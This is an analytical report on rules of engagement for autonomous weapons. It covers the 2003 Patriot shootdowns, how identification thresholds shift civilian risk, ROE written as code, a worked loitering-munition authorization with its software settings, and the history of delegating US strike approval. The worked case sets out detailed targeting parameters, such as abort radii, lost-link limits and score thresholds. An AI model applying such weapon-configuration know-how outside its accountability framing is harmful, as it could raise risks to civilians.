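**The British Tornado.** On 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. The battery challenged it with a radio signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence published the British inquiry's findings in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The inquiry identified several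 contributing factors:

- The criteria in Patriot's computer covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were "very broad". The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.
- The ROE for anti-radiation missiles were not robust enough to stop the crew from firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft.
- The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.
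- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace. The battery also lacked one set of identification codes that all coalition aircraft used.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the crew no warning.

The crew obeyed its ROE, and *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense' (2004)* reports that the US investigation reached the same conclusion, although the investigation's public summary put more emphasis on the failed transponder. The written rule allowed self-defense against anti-radiation missiles, and the software's criteria determined what counted as one. Those criteria contributed more to the shootdown than the rule did, and the published summary of the British inquiry does not name the people who chose them.

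After the first shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley reports that they had batteries switch their launchers to standby but leave the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but a launcher in ready status would fire at once if the system was in automatic mode, and one did. The interceptor found no missile at the predicted place, but its seeker detected a Navy F/A-18 nearby. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

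The official account differs from Hawley's on what the headquarters intended. According to the investigators' summary in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, after two batteries reported an incoming missile, the command center staff believed they had to launch an interceptor quickly. If so, the order to make the launcher ready was an order to fire. In Hawley's version, the commanders had added a human decision to the process without noticing that two settings together canceled it. The directive now addresses this danger by requiring controls to show clearly which actions the operator must take and which the system will take.

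An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army taught them to do. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), he found that operational tests had already shown that the software tended to misclassify aircraft. The developers had not fully fixed the problem, and crew training had never included a warning about it. He traced the causes to choices that concept developers, software engineers, procedure writers, trainers and commanders had made years before. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had also trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years and had lost some of their skill at keeping track of aircraft.

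After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the units from firing, even in self-defense, unless an Air Force controller specifically approved the shot. This restriction is hard to reconcile with the standing rules, under which unit commanders always keep the right of self-defense. It also made Patriot nearly useless against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too soon for anyone to get approval. Commanders evidently found it easier to change the written rules than the software, and similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

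The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary, recommended more operator control over Patriot's major actions. Hawley supports that aim but doubts that people can exercise such control reliably, because it requires hours of attention to a machine that is nearly always right. He reports that the Pentagon's older requirement for "positive human control" had little effect, because officials considered it met if someone was sitting at the console.

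### The threshold example

Patriot's error rate was low per flight but high per engagement. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000. But US Patriot units carried out only 11 engagements in the war, and two of those, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a very rare mistake could account for a large share of the engagements.

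The MIT slides give the argument for accepting such mistakes. Failing to fire at a missile could kill thousands of people, while firing at a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. That favors a system that fires readily, as long as real missiles are reasonably common among the objects it detects.

The same arithmetic applies to a drone that looks for vehicles. Recognition software typically gives each object a score, and the weapon treats the object as a target if the score passes a threshold. Suppose an area contains 20 military vehicles and 980 civilian ones, and the ROE permit attacks only on the military vehicles. The figures below are invented, and both columns describe the same software.

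| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of military vehicles it detects | 95% | 80% |
| Share of civilian vehicles it wrongly flags | 2% | 0.1% |
| Military vehicles flagged | 19 | 16 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | About 20 | About 1 |
| Civilian share of everything flagged | About half | About 6% |

Lowering the threshold catches three more military vehicles and puts about 19 more civilian vehicles at risk. The written rule is the same in both columns, so whoever sets the threshold decides how much risk civilians bear.

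A vehicle flagged at the lower threshold is slightly more likely to be civilian than military, but an officer could easily misread the numbers. Told that the software detects 95 percent of military vehicles, the officer might conclude that it is right 95 percent of the time. That would sound like enough for "positive identification", which US ROE often require and which is usually defined as reasonable certainty that the target is a lawful one.

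The result also depends on the mix of vehicles. On a test range with 500 military and 500 civilian vehicles, the lower threshold would flag 475 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones, so about 98 percent of the flagged vehicles would be military. The testers would be reporting honestly if they gave that figure, even though the drone would be dangerous on a road full of civilian traffic.

"About 1" is also only an average. If the errors are independent, the higher threshold will flag no civilian vehicles in about 38 percent of such missions and two or more in about 26 percent. But real errors tend to cluster. Software that mistakes one farm truck for a missile launcher will probably make the same mistake with every truck of that model, on every drone that runs it.

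The commander is best placed to choose the threshold, because the right one depends on the mission. More risk may be justified if the 20 vehicles are launchers about to fire on a city than if they are supply trucks. But the commander needs error rates measured in similar conditions, which only the testers can provide. The drone also needs a control that lets someone change the threshold, or the contractor's setting will apply to every mission.

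The Secretary could partly address this in the ROE by requiring, for example, that at least nine in ten flagged vehicles be military. Only the higher threshold would meet that requirement. Staffs would have to estimate the mix of traffic before each mission. Those estimates would often be poor, but someone would at least have to make and record them. *Hands on the Trigger* proposes certifying weapons before the Pentagon awards a contract, so that officials can review such design choices. Officials would then see the factory setting, but a commander could still choose a bad setting for a particular road.

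No threshold removes the risk entirely. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, said people must be confident AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", according to the Association of Defense Communities' *Push For AI in Battle Met with Calls for Caution* (2026). Taken literally, "only" would rule out any use of the drone in this example.

### Rules written as code

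*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes making the ROE themselves executable. In the proposed system, a planner writes an order in the usual format and attaches programmable clauses to its paragraphs. Each clause states a condition, what it permits or forbids, and any required notice. A legal officer reviews the clauses, and the approving officer's signature registers them to a specific weapon or vehicle.

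The worked example is a search and rescue drone in a fictional mountain exercise. Before launch, a control system sends the drone a set of clauses, which run on a separate chip. The chip checks each maneuver and blocks any that the clauses do not allow, whether or not the drone has a link. While the drone is out of contact, it may act only within the limits set in the plan. For a military mission, these could include the area, the period and the classes of target. When the link returns, the drone sends a record of each decision, and it stops if a commander has revoked its authority in the meantime.

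This would fix some of the problems with ROE messages. Staffs could tell which version of the rules each weapon was carrying, and an investigator could find the officer who approved it. Australia's defence department already requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for each function that uses AI, and written records when accountability passes to someone else. The US directive has no equivalent for individual settings. The proposal would also make any unauthorized software change grounds for revoking the weapon's authority, which would catch some updates that should have gone back for testing.

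This work has considerable limits. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, and a rescue drone that wrongly refuses a maneuver is a much simpler case than a weapon that wrongly attacks. They also list empirical validation as an open question.

The clauses would also depend on the output of the weapon's sensors and software. If a clause had allowed self-defense against anti-radiation missiles in 2003, the chip would have accepted Patriot's mistaken classification of the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and allowed the shot. The record would then have shown a properly authorized engagement. A lawyer can check that a clause requires a score of 0.9, but needs the test data to know how many farm trucks score 0.9.

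Blycha and colleagues write that their system applies the commander's judgment to each engagement before the weapon acts, but the commander made that judgment earlier, perhaps without imagining the situation the weapon would face. For some kinds of attack they would require approval on behalf of several officers. Enforcement software administered by each officer's organization would give this approval, possibly without any of the officers having looked at the target.

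The proposal is therefore most useful for rules that already translate well into weapon settings, such as boundaries, deadlines and lists of permitted targets. To code hostile intent and proportionality, drafters would first have to replace them with something measurable, and a signed clause could make that substitute look more authoritative than it is.

### The revised targeting doctrine

The Pentagon's general guidance on choosing targets may be moving toward more autonomy. On 25 June 2026, Bloomberg reported, citing internal documents, that the Pentagon had approved a revised joint targeting doctrine in April. The doctrine describes how the services should work together, from picking a target to assessing the damage. The Pentagon did not announce the change and has not released the text, so the public version is still the one from 2018.

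Accounts of the Bloomberg report differ in emphasis. Amoussou's *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (2026) says the revised doctrine opens the way to greater use of AI in designating targets. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* goes further, claiming that the doctrine moves people from initiating strikes to monitoring strikes that AI initiates. A Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), is more careful. It relays that people initiate actions under the current rules, and that the doctrine raises the possibility of a later shift to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. The reasons given are the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress with AI. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs responded that the revision came from years of study and drew on lessons learned.

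Sputnik's version is probably closer to the text because it separates the present rule from the future possibility, although Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in the story. SoftwareSeni's reading would make the doctrine a much more drastic change than Bloomberg's other readers describe. The meaning of "initiate" is also unclear. If software proposes a target and an officer approves it, the software has started the process, but the officer still decides whether to attack.

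The doctrine can change what staffs regard as normal, including how much they expect a person to check, but it does not replace the ROE or the reviews under Directive 3000.09. Human Rights Watch wants states to explain in their doctrine how they will maintain protection for civilians when they use AI in attacks. While the revised text is unpublished, nobody outside the government can tell whether it includes such an explanation.

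Some in the military community say the United States is more cautious. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are the ones trying to replace people with AI, giving the example of a weapon that fires automatically when its sensor detects movement. But US air defenses have fired automatically for decades, so the difference is partly in which targets a military allows such weapons to attack and how well it chooses their settings.

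### What a supplier can control

A company that supplies an AI model may forbid certain uses in its contract, train the model to refuse some requests, or change how the model responds through a later update. Each of these could affect what a commander can do, though none is a rule of engagement.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The Pentagon ended its contract with Anthropic and designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was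 a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

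The government is reasonably concerned about who controls a model, because a commander who has planned around it needs to know that the company will not change or restrict it during an operation. The Secretary, unlike a company's executives, answers to the President for the use of force. But a company may know better than its customer where its model is unreliable, so its refusal to supply the model for autonomous weapons can be a warning about the model's limits as well as a policy position.

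The dispute was about permitted uses of a general-purpose model. No public evidence shows that Anthropic set any weapon's identification threshold or target list. Sputnik relays media reports that US planners used the Maven Smart System, which included Claude, to select targets in Iran. If those reports are correct, Claude was a tool for advising people. SIPRI sees a different danger in such tools, which is that people may come to rely on the software so much that they approve whatever it recommends.

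A supplier also keeps most of its influence when contractual restrictions are removed. Any supplier the Pentagon uses will choose the training data, decide which errors to work hardest on and set the default values. The Pentagon could reduce that influence by running fixed versions on its own computers, testing every update and requiring the supplier to disclose the settings that affect targeting. Without these measures, a contract that allows "any lawful use" gives the Pentagon the right to use the model in a weapon, but the supplier still decides much of how the model distinguishes a tank from a truck.

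## A worked case: rules for an autonomous weapon in one operation

Suppose the United States is at war with a country called Gray, and the proper authority has declared Gray's air defense forces hostile. US aircraft must cross farmland before dawn, and Gray's mobile radars can guide missiles at them. A joint task force wants to destroy the radars first with loitering munitions, small drones that circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it. The munitions would search a 40 by 30 km box from 22:00 to 04:00. Gray is jamming radio links, so operators cannot count on seeing each target before a munition attacks it.

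Each munition can fly for two hours, so the task force plans to launch four at 22:00, four at midnight and four at 02:00. Senior Pentagon officials have already approved the munition for this kind of target and terrain. Someone still has to decide whether the munitions may choose their own targets tonight, and within what limits.

This is one of the easiest cases for an autonomous weapon. A military radar is a lawful target by its nature, so nobody has to work out what the enemy is using it for. According to the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, militaries already use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. The ICRC warns that these constraints are loosening. In this operation, the task force cannot be sure that civilians will stay out of the box or that it can supervise the munitions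 through the jamming.

### The request

We assume for now that the Secretary has reserved autonomous attack, so nobody may use it without a specific measure. The draft below follows the six-paragraph pattern of the instruction's sample messages. Its first two paragraphs do not apply, as in the sample request.

> **From:** Commander, Joint Task Force Harrow
>
> **To:** The combatant commander, for submission to the Secretary of Defense through the Chairman
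>
> **Info:** The Secretary, the Chairman, the air component commander
>
> **Subject:** ROE Request Serial One
>
> **References:** (A) Our operation order. (B) The message declaring Gray's air defense forces hostile. (C) The message in which the Secretary reserved autonomous attack.
>
> **1.** Not applicable.
>
> **2.** Not applicable.
>
> **3. Measure requested.** We request the measure in reference C with the following terms. We may launch up to 12 loitering munitions that select and attack Gray's mobile air defense radars without an operator approving each target. They may attack only the three radar models listed in reference A, only while the radar is transmitting, only inside the box drawn in reference A, and only between 22:00 tonight and 04:00 tomorrow. While we know of civilian traffic in the box or within 5 km of it, we will launch nothing and recall every munition we can reach.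 A munition that loses contact for five minutes must stop searching.
>
> **4. Measures canceled.** None.
>
> **5. Earlier measures that continue.** All measures in the current authorization continue, and we list them in full.
>
> **6. Explanation.** Gray moves its radars often and jams our links, so an operator may not be able to approve each attack in time. Our surveillance saw no civilian traffic in the box after 21:00 on the past three nights. If you refuse, we will have to send crewed aircraft to hunt the radars or postpone the crossing.

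The last sentence follows a rule in the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), an unclassified guide that any country can use. The handbook requires every request to explain the consequences of a refusal. The US sample request gives a reason for the measure but does not describe what would happen without it. Stating the consequences lets the Secretary compare the risk from the munitions with the risk to pilots.

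The permission also expires automatically at 04:00. Without an end time, it would pass to the next commander unless someone remembered to cancel it.

### The settings behind it

A planner has to turn paragraph 3 into values for the software, and some of those values appear nowhere in the request.

| Setting | Value in this case | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Target class | Three radar models, only while transmitting | Crews who switch off their radars escape |
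| Area | 38 by 28 km, leaving a 1 km margin inside the box for navigation errors | About 11% of the box goes unsearched |
| Time | 22:00 to 04:00, with two hours per munition | Radars that arrive later survive |
| Identification | Both the radio signal and the camera image must match, with a minimum score based on tests in similar terrain | Fog or camouflage can prevent an attack |
| Attacks | One per munition, 12 in total | Two munitions may choose the same radar |
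| Abort | A car or bus within 150 meters, or an operator's command | People on foot do not stop an attack |
| Lost link | Stop searching after five minutes and fly to an empty disposal site | Gray can defeat the munitions by jamming them |

The abort condition is the hardest to get right. If the munition had to abort whenever anyone was within 150 meters, it would almost never attack, because a mobile radar has a crew and support trucks around it. So it aborts for cars and buses but not for people on foot. This setting would not protect a farmer who walks over to talk to the soldiers, and the person approving the request ought to know that.

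The planner can work out the lost-link setting from how far a car could travel while the munition searches without contact. A car traveling at 60 km/h covers 5 km in five minutes. If surveillance aircraft watch the box and a belt 5 km wide around it, and both are clear when the link fails, no car at that speed can reach the box before a munition with a five-minute limit stops searching. The aircraft would have to watch 50 by 40 km, or 2,000 square kilometers. A 20-minute limit would require a belt 20 km wide and increase the area to 5,600 square kilometers. The task force can therefore let the munitions search longer without contact only if it can watch more ground. A careful planner would add a margin for faster cars and for the delay before anyone notices them.

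A Secretary who approves paragraph 3 has approved the five minutes but not the 150 meters, the need for two matching signs or the minimum score. The staff should attach the settings to the request. Otherwise, the Secretary will approve only part of what determines who gets hurt.

### Three ways to divide the decision

The request assumed that the Secretary had reserved autonomous attack. The task force could also rely on the permissive default, or the combatant commander could limit what the task force may do. The times in the table are estimates because the released instruction sets no deadlines.

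| | Permissive default | Combatant commander's limits | Secretary's reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The task force commander | The task force commander, within the combatant commander's limits on area, time and target class | The Secretary |
| Time to loosen a rule | Minutes | One to several hours | Hours to days, unless the Secretary has approved the change in advance |
| Record | The mission plan and logs | A numbered authorization and a notice to the Secretary | The request, its reasons and the Secretary's answer |
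| If civilians enter the box | Their safety depends on the abort conditions and on the commander | An attack could harm them and still comply with all three limits | The permission stands until a condition in it applies or someone suspends it |
| If the link fails | The planner's setting applies | The planner's setting applies, unless the commander has added a limit on lost links | The condition in the grant applies, if it has one |

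Tightening the rules is quick in every column, because any commander may do it first and notify the Secretary afterward.

Under the **permissive default**, the task force sends no request. The commander approves the mission and planners load the settings. A commander can find some support for this in the Navy's legal guidance. The Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander’s Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* reports that the 2022 edition has a new section on autonomous systems, which clarifies that the law of war does not prohibit autonomy in weapons that comply with the rules for all weapons.

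The main advantage is that the people with the latest intelligence can act on it. Suppose Gray's crews switch off their radars at 23:15 and hide them under trees. The munitions in the air find nothing, because they need a radar signal. The commander could have the munitions for the midnight launch set to search by camera alone, and the change would take only as long as loading the new settings.

But a search by camera alone is much riskier, since a radar truck under a net looks much like other trucks. One officer could approve it in 45 minutes without sending a message outside the headquarters. The search might also go beyond what the senior reviewers approved, and the officer would have to notice that under time pressure. The duty to notify the Secretary of supplemental measures would not apply, because nobody had issued any. The Department of Defense directive requires data sources that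 relevant personnel can audit. An investigator might learn from those data what the munition detected, but probably not why the officer dropped the requirement for a signal.

The combatant commander's limits narrow a freedom that the task force already has under the permissive default. The combatant commander can see what neighboring forces are doing and may know, for example, that another unit is about to move refugees through the box. The limits also leave a better record. The Department of Defense instruction requires combatant commanders to notify the Secretary, through the Chairman, of all supplemental measures that did not need the Secretary's approval. They must do so "as soon as practicable", which could be after the munitions have flown. The instruction also requires that the current ROE be available on classified command websites. But the Secretary could read that attacks must stay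 inside a certain box without learning that software will choose the targets.

Limits on area, time and target class also do little to protect civilians who arrive unexpectedly. Suppose buses carrying villagers away from shelling enter the box at 23:40, within the permitted hours, and pass a radar that is transmitting beside the road. The radar is a listed model and is inside the box. An attack on it could kill the passengers and still comply with every rule the combatant commander wrote, although it might violate the law of war. The combatant commander could reduce this risk by adding two rules, one on civilian vehicles and one on lost links.

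**The Secretary's reservation.** This puts the decision with the civilian who answers to the President for it, which is appropriate if an accident could widen the war or make the United States lose an ally's support. The task force has to explain itself before launch, and there is a record even if the Secretary refuses. But the Secretary probably knows less about the box than anyone else involved. When the radars go silent at 23:15, a new request has to pass through the combatant command and the Chairman, and the answer may come after the last launch at 02:00. Officers may also treat the Secretary's signature as settling matters the Secretary never considered, such as the 150 meters.

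When the buses arrive, the task force commander can suspend the attacks at once under any of these arrangements, but a munition that has lost its link cannot receive the order. Under the draft request, such a munition would stop searching within five minutes. If the planner had set it to carry on, one launched at midnight that lost contact immediately could search for targets for two hours with no one able to stop it, regardless of how senior the official who approved the mission was.

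### How NATO would handle it

NATO drafts its ROE from a catalogue in document MC 362/1. In *Control Through ROE in Military Operations* (2021), Boddens Hosang, a legal official at the Dutch defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, describes such catalogues as collections of sample rules with blanks to fill in. Military commanders request the rules they need for an operation. The North Atlantic Council, in which the allied governments decide jointly, releases the rules, and the commanders implement the ones they receive.

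Cole and colleagues use a similar procedure with three kinds of message: a request, an authorization or denial, and an implementation. A commander who implements the rules may add restrictions or withhold some rules from subordinates but cannot exceed what higher authority approved. Each message repeats the full list of rules in force, so a unit needs to keep only the latest one. This largely solves the problem of drafters forgetting to say whether an old measure continues.

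In the handbook's example, a force enforcing UN sanctions asks for two new rules. One would permit force against anyone who forcibly interferes with the mission, and the other would let the force enter a neighboring country's territorial sea to stop smugglers. Its superior grants the first and refuses the second because of pending UN diplomacy. Listing rules separately lets political leaders refuse one without stopping the operation. It also allows clerical errors. The sample authorization's opening paragraph names rule 20C, which was already in force, instead of the new rule, 20D.

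Under the handbook, if the ROE do not address a measure, commanders must assume that they have no authority for it beyond self-defense. This is the opposite of the US default. It is the handbook's own approach, not a statement of NATO policy. NATO's definition, as Boddens Hosang quotes it, describes ROE as directives that define when, how and to what degree forces may use force or take provocative actions. That fits the restrictive reading but does not by itself prohibit everything unlisted.

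The handbook exempts some actions from needing a rule. Ships can exercise their ordinary navigation rights without one. Direct fire, and indirect fire whose impact an observer can see, are permitted unless a rule restricts them, but unobserved indirect fire needs a rule. A loitering munition could switch categories in mid-flight. While an operator watches through its camera, the attack resembles observed fire. If jamming cuts the video, nobody sees the impact, and a force without a rule for unobserved fire arguably no longer has authority for the attack.

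A drafter using the Sanremo handbook for the radar hunt would need at least these four rules, whose numbers are the handbook's own:

- 20C, which permits deadly force to accomplish the mission.
- 27B, which permits unobserved indirect fire in specified situations.
- 30A, which permits attacks on declared hostile forces in a specified area.
- 31C, which specifies how the force must identify targets. Here it could require both an intercepted signal and a camera image.

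The handbook also makes some rules compulsory, including ones on self-defense, warnings and neutral countries. Together these would cover most of the draft request, but none of them deals with who or what selects the target. A commander with all of these rules could argue that they already allow the munitions to find and attack targets on their own, because the handbook leaves the tactical use of approved rules to the commander's judgment. A restrictive system therefore controls autonomy only if the people who release the rules include a rule about autonomy.

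The Sanremo handbook has no rule on uncrewed or autonomous weapons. Its rules on naval mines are the closest. It has separate rules for armed mines, which explode under preset conditions, and controlled mines, which are harmless until someone activates them. A drafter could use a spare rule number to make the same distinction for loitering munitions.

The *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* (2022), published in the US Naval War College's *International Law Studies*, is a similar guide to drafting national and multinational ROE. Its abstract doesn't mention uncrewed or autonomous weapons, so a drafter should check its list of rules before writing a new rule. The Navy handbook with the section on autonomy, also from 2022, is a different book.

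Neither the Sanremo nor the Newport handbook gives anyone authority to attack. The Army lawyers' *Rules of Engagement* recommends the Sanremo handbook for multinational exercises, where it helps staffs build a table of what each country's forces may do. Such a table would be useful for the radar hunt if an allied unit also had loitering munitions, because that unit might need its own government's permission for an attack that a US unit could carry out by default.

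### Slow rules and prepared packages

Boddens Hosang argues that ROE in their present form are adequate for autonomous weapons but may eventually have to become specific to each weapon instead of addressing operators in general. The draft request is already this specific, and it would soon be out of date. It covers three radar models, and Gray could field a fourth next week. A software update could also change what a score of 0.9 means. If every such change needed a new measure, the rules would fall behind, or staffs would write them so vaguely that they never needed changing.

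Experts tried this kind of drafting on a fictional case at a workshop in The Hague in November 2024. According to the Asser Institute's *Controlling Military Artificial Intelligence Harnessing Rules of Engagement and Military Directives* (2025), they asked whether traditional numbered ROE could include instructions about AI. They agreed that ROE remain fundamental, but that AI may also require more flexible directives written for the specific context.

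In the radar hunt, the ROE could cover the kind of target, the box, the hours and the time a munition may search without contact. A separate directive could list the radar models and minimum scores, and the task force commander could update it. Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy notes in *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a post for the Lieber Institute, that ROE usually specify which level of command may change which limits. The ROE could therefore also limit the commander's changes to the directive, and should at least specify how low the commander may set the minimum score. Otherwise the commander could greatly increase the danger to civilians without changing any rule the Secretary had approved.

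This would keep the rules from going out of date so quickly, but it would not help at 23:15, when the task force wants to drop the requirement for a signal. The staff can prepare alternatives for that during planning, using what the Sanremo handbook calls a retained rule. Higher authority approves the rule's text in advance, but it takes effect only when a named commander activates it. The activation can cover a single attack or a set period, area or mission. The commander can activate the rule by the quickest available means, with formal confirmation afterward.

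For this operation, the Secretary could approve the following packages a few days ahead.

| Package | What the munitions may do | Who may activate it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal search | Attack a transmitting radar by themselves when signal and image both match | The task force commander |
| Silent radars, working link | Search by camera, with an operator approving each target | The task force commander |
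| Silent radars, poor link | Search by camera and attack by themselves, for one launch only, after an hour without civilian traffic | The combatant commander |
| Stop | Nothing; crews cancel further launches and recall the munitions they can reach | Any commander in the chain |

The second package is the best first response to the silent radars. Because an operator selects each target, it would not be an autonomous attack under Directive 3000.09, and it may not need the Secretary's permission. The third package is the dangerous one, so it should be available only if testers have tried the munition in that mode and the senior reviewers have approved it. With the packages in place, the task force could respond at 23:15 with a local order or one call to the combatant commander.

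Planners have neglected this kind of preparation before. In a 1983 article, also called *Rules of Engagement*, J. Ashley Roach complained that too few planners and commanders sought contingent approval for additional or relaxed rules, and found that forces rarely practiced using their ROE. Planning and training may have improved since then, but packages would still fail if nobody requested them or rehearsed the switch. The Asser Institute's announcement of its brief, *Can Rules of Engagement and military directives effectively control military AI?* (2025), also calls for thorough risk assessments and continuing training for operators. An exercise could measure how long after the decision the next four munitions receive their new settings.

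However, a Secretary who approves packages on Monday cannot yet know what conditions will be on Thursday night, and people are tempted to use a permission they already have. Each package should therefore have an expiry date and a stated trigger, and whoever activates it should have to notify the Secretary immediately.

With those conditions, reserving the decision for the Secretary is the best arrangement for the first few missions of this kind. It leaves the fullest record, and most of the delay comes during planning, when there is time for it. The argument weakens as such missions become routine, because by the fiftieth radar hunt the Secretary would probably either delegate the decision or sign without reading the settings.

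## How far down approval has been delegated in practice

Since 2009, presidents, Secretaries of Defense and field commanders have repeatedly changed who may approve an attack. The publicly known changes concerned targets chosen by people, not by autonomous weapons, but they are still the best available evidence of what happens when approval moves up or down the chain of command.

Not all of these changes came through ROE messages. A general's directive, a presidential policy or an execute order (which the Secretary issues at the President's direction to start an operation) can also set the level of approval.

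### Afghanistan in 2009 and 2017

In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, issued a tactical directive that allowed air and artillery attacks on residential compounds only under conditions his headquarters prescribed. It made an exception for self-defense when troops had no other way to counter a threat. Officers on the ground had more discretion before, although a 2008 directive had urged restraint.

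McChrystal's reason was that civilian deaths turned Afghans against the coalition, so a unit could win a firefight and still set back the war. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) provides some evidence for this. It estimates that when the coalition caused two civilian casualties in an average-sized Afghan district, about six extra violent incidents followed over the next six weeks.

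The UN mission in Afghanistan attributed 828 civilian deaths to Afghan government and international forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010. Deaths from airstrikes fell from 552 to 171 over the same period, even though President Obama was sending tens of thousands more troops. The directive probably contributed to the decline, but the UN's figures do not separate its effect from that of other changes in how the coalition fought.

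Some soldiers and Marines blamed the new rules for American deaths. In September 2009, insurgents ambushed a group of Afghan troops and US advisers near the village of Ganjgal, and a nearby headquarters did not provide the artillery and air support they asked for. Five Americans died. Military investigators put much of the blame on negligent leadership at that headquarters, not on the rules. But officers who fear punishment for killing civilians may refuse support that the rules allow.

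General David Petraeus tried to deal with this when he took over in 2010 by issuing a revised directive that barred subordinate commanders from adding restrictions without his approval. The directive took away the freedom to tighten rules that the SROE normally give commanders.

In 2017 the Trump administration gave US commanders in Afghanistan more freedom to order air strikes. After the coalition's combat mission ended in 2014, the Obama administration had limited when US aircraft could attack the Taliban. In August 2017 President Trump announced that he had lifted restrictions on the Secretary of Defense and commanders in the field, and complained of micromanagement from Washington. In October, Secretary of Defense Jim Mattis told Congress that he had dropped a requirement for the enemy to be close to friendly forces, which allowed commanders to strike a Taliban camp far from any Afghan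 or American unit.

US aircraft released 1,337 weapons in Afghanistan in 2016 and 7,423 in 2019. Neta Crawford, writing for Brown University's Costs of War project in 2020, found that civilian deaths from international airstrikes rose by about 330 percent over the same period, and linked the rise to the looser rules. By these figures, deaths rose 4.3-fold and weapons released 5.6-fold, so deaths per weapon did not increase. If the looser rules caused more deaths, it was probably by allowing more strikes rather than by making each strike more dangerous. The administration also wanted to push the Taliban into negotiations, and might have bombed more heavily even under the old rules.

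NATO published parts of McChrystal's directive within days but withheld the conditions for attacking houses. The 2017 change became public through a presidential speech and testimony to Congress, neither of which included the text of the new rules.

### Limits on expected civilian deaths

A casualty limit can also determine who approves a strike. If planners estimate that a strike will kill more civilians than the limit, the decision goes to someone more senior. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed approval from Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported that commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld approved them all. Requiring the Secretary's approval therefore does not ensure that any strikes will be refused, although in this case it may have discouraged commanders from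 proposing some.

In April 2016, USA Today reported that the Pentagon had loosened its limits on expected civilian deaths in the war against Islamic State. In some areas commanders could approve strikes expected to kill up to ten civilians, and some of these decisions had moved from Central Command's headquarters to the general in charge of the campaign. Officials said the aim was to attack more of the group's important targets.

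Commanders can avoid higher-level approval by calling a strike self-defense. A 2021 New York Times investigation reported that Talon Anvil, a secret strike cell in Syria, classified most of its strikes this way and so skipped slower checks. The official level of approval may therefore differ from the level at which people actually decide.

A casualty limit also relies on an accurate estimate of civilian deaths. If analysts mistake a building full of children for a barracks, they may expect no civilian deaths, and the decision stays with a junior commander.

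### Four sets of White House rules

Presidents have also set rules for strikes and raids against suspected terrorists outside recognized war zones. Each time these rules have changed, so has the level at which operations must be approved.

| Year | Who approved the targets | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Senior officials from several agencies reviewed each named target, and the President decided if they disagreed or if the target was American | A White House summary in 2013, then a redacted text in 2016 after a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union |
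| 2017 | The President approved a plan for each country, and commanders chose targets within it | Press reports in 2017, then a redacted text in 2021 after lawsuits |
| 2022 | The President approved each name added to the target list, with exceptions such as self-defense | Press reports in 2022, then a redacted text in 2023 after a lawsuit by The New York Times |
| 2025 | Commanders, with fewer restrictions from Washington | A CBS News report in February 2025, which Hegseth appeared to confirm on social media |

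Obama presented the 2013 rules as a way to keep drone use disciplined and legitimate. They required "near certainty" that a strike would not kill or injure civilians. Trump's officials thought the reviews were slow and wanted commanders to be able to act when they found a target. The 2017 rules kept near certainty as a general standard, but Biden's officials reportedly found that some country plans accepted less certainty for adult men. The 2022 rules returned decisions about individual targets to the White House. In 2025 Hegseth reportedly relaxed the rules. The change also widened the range of people that commanders could target.

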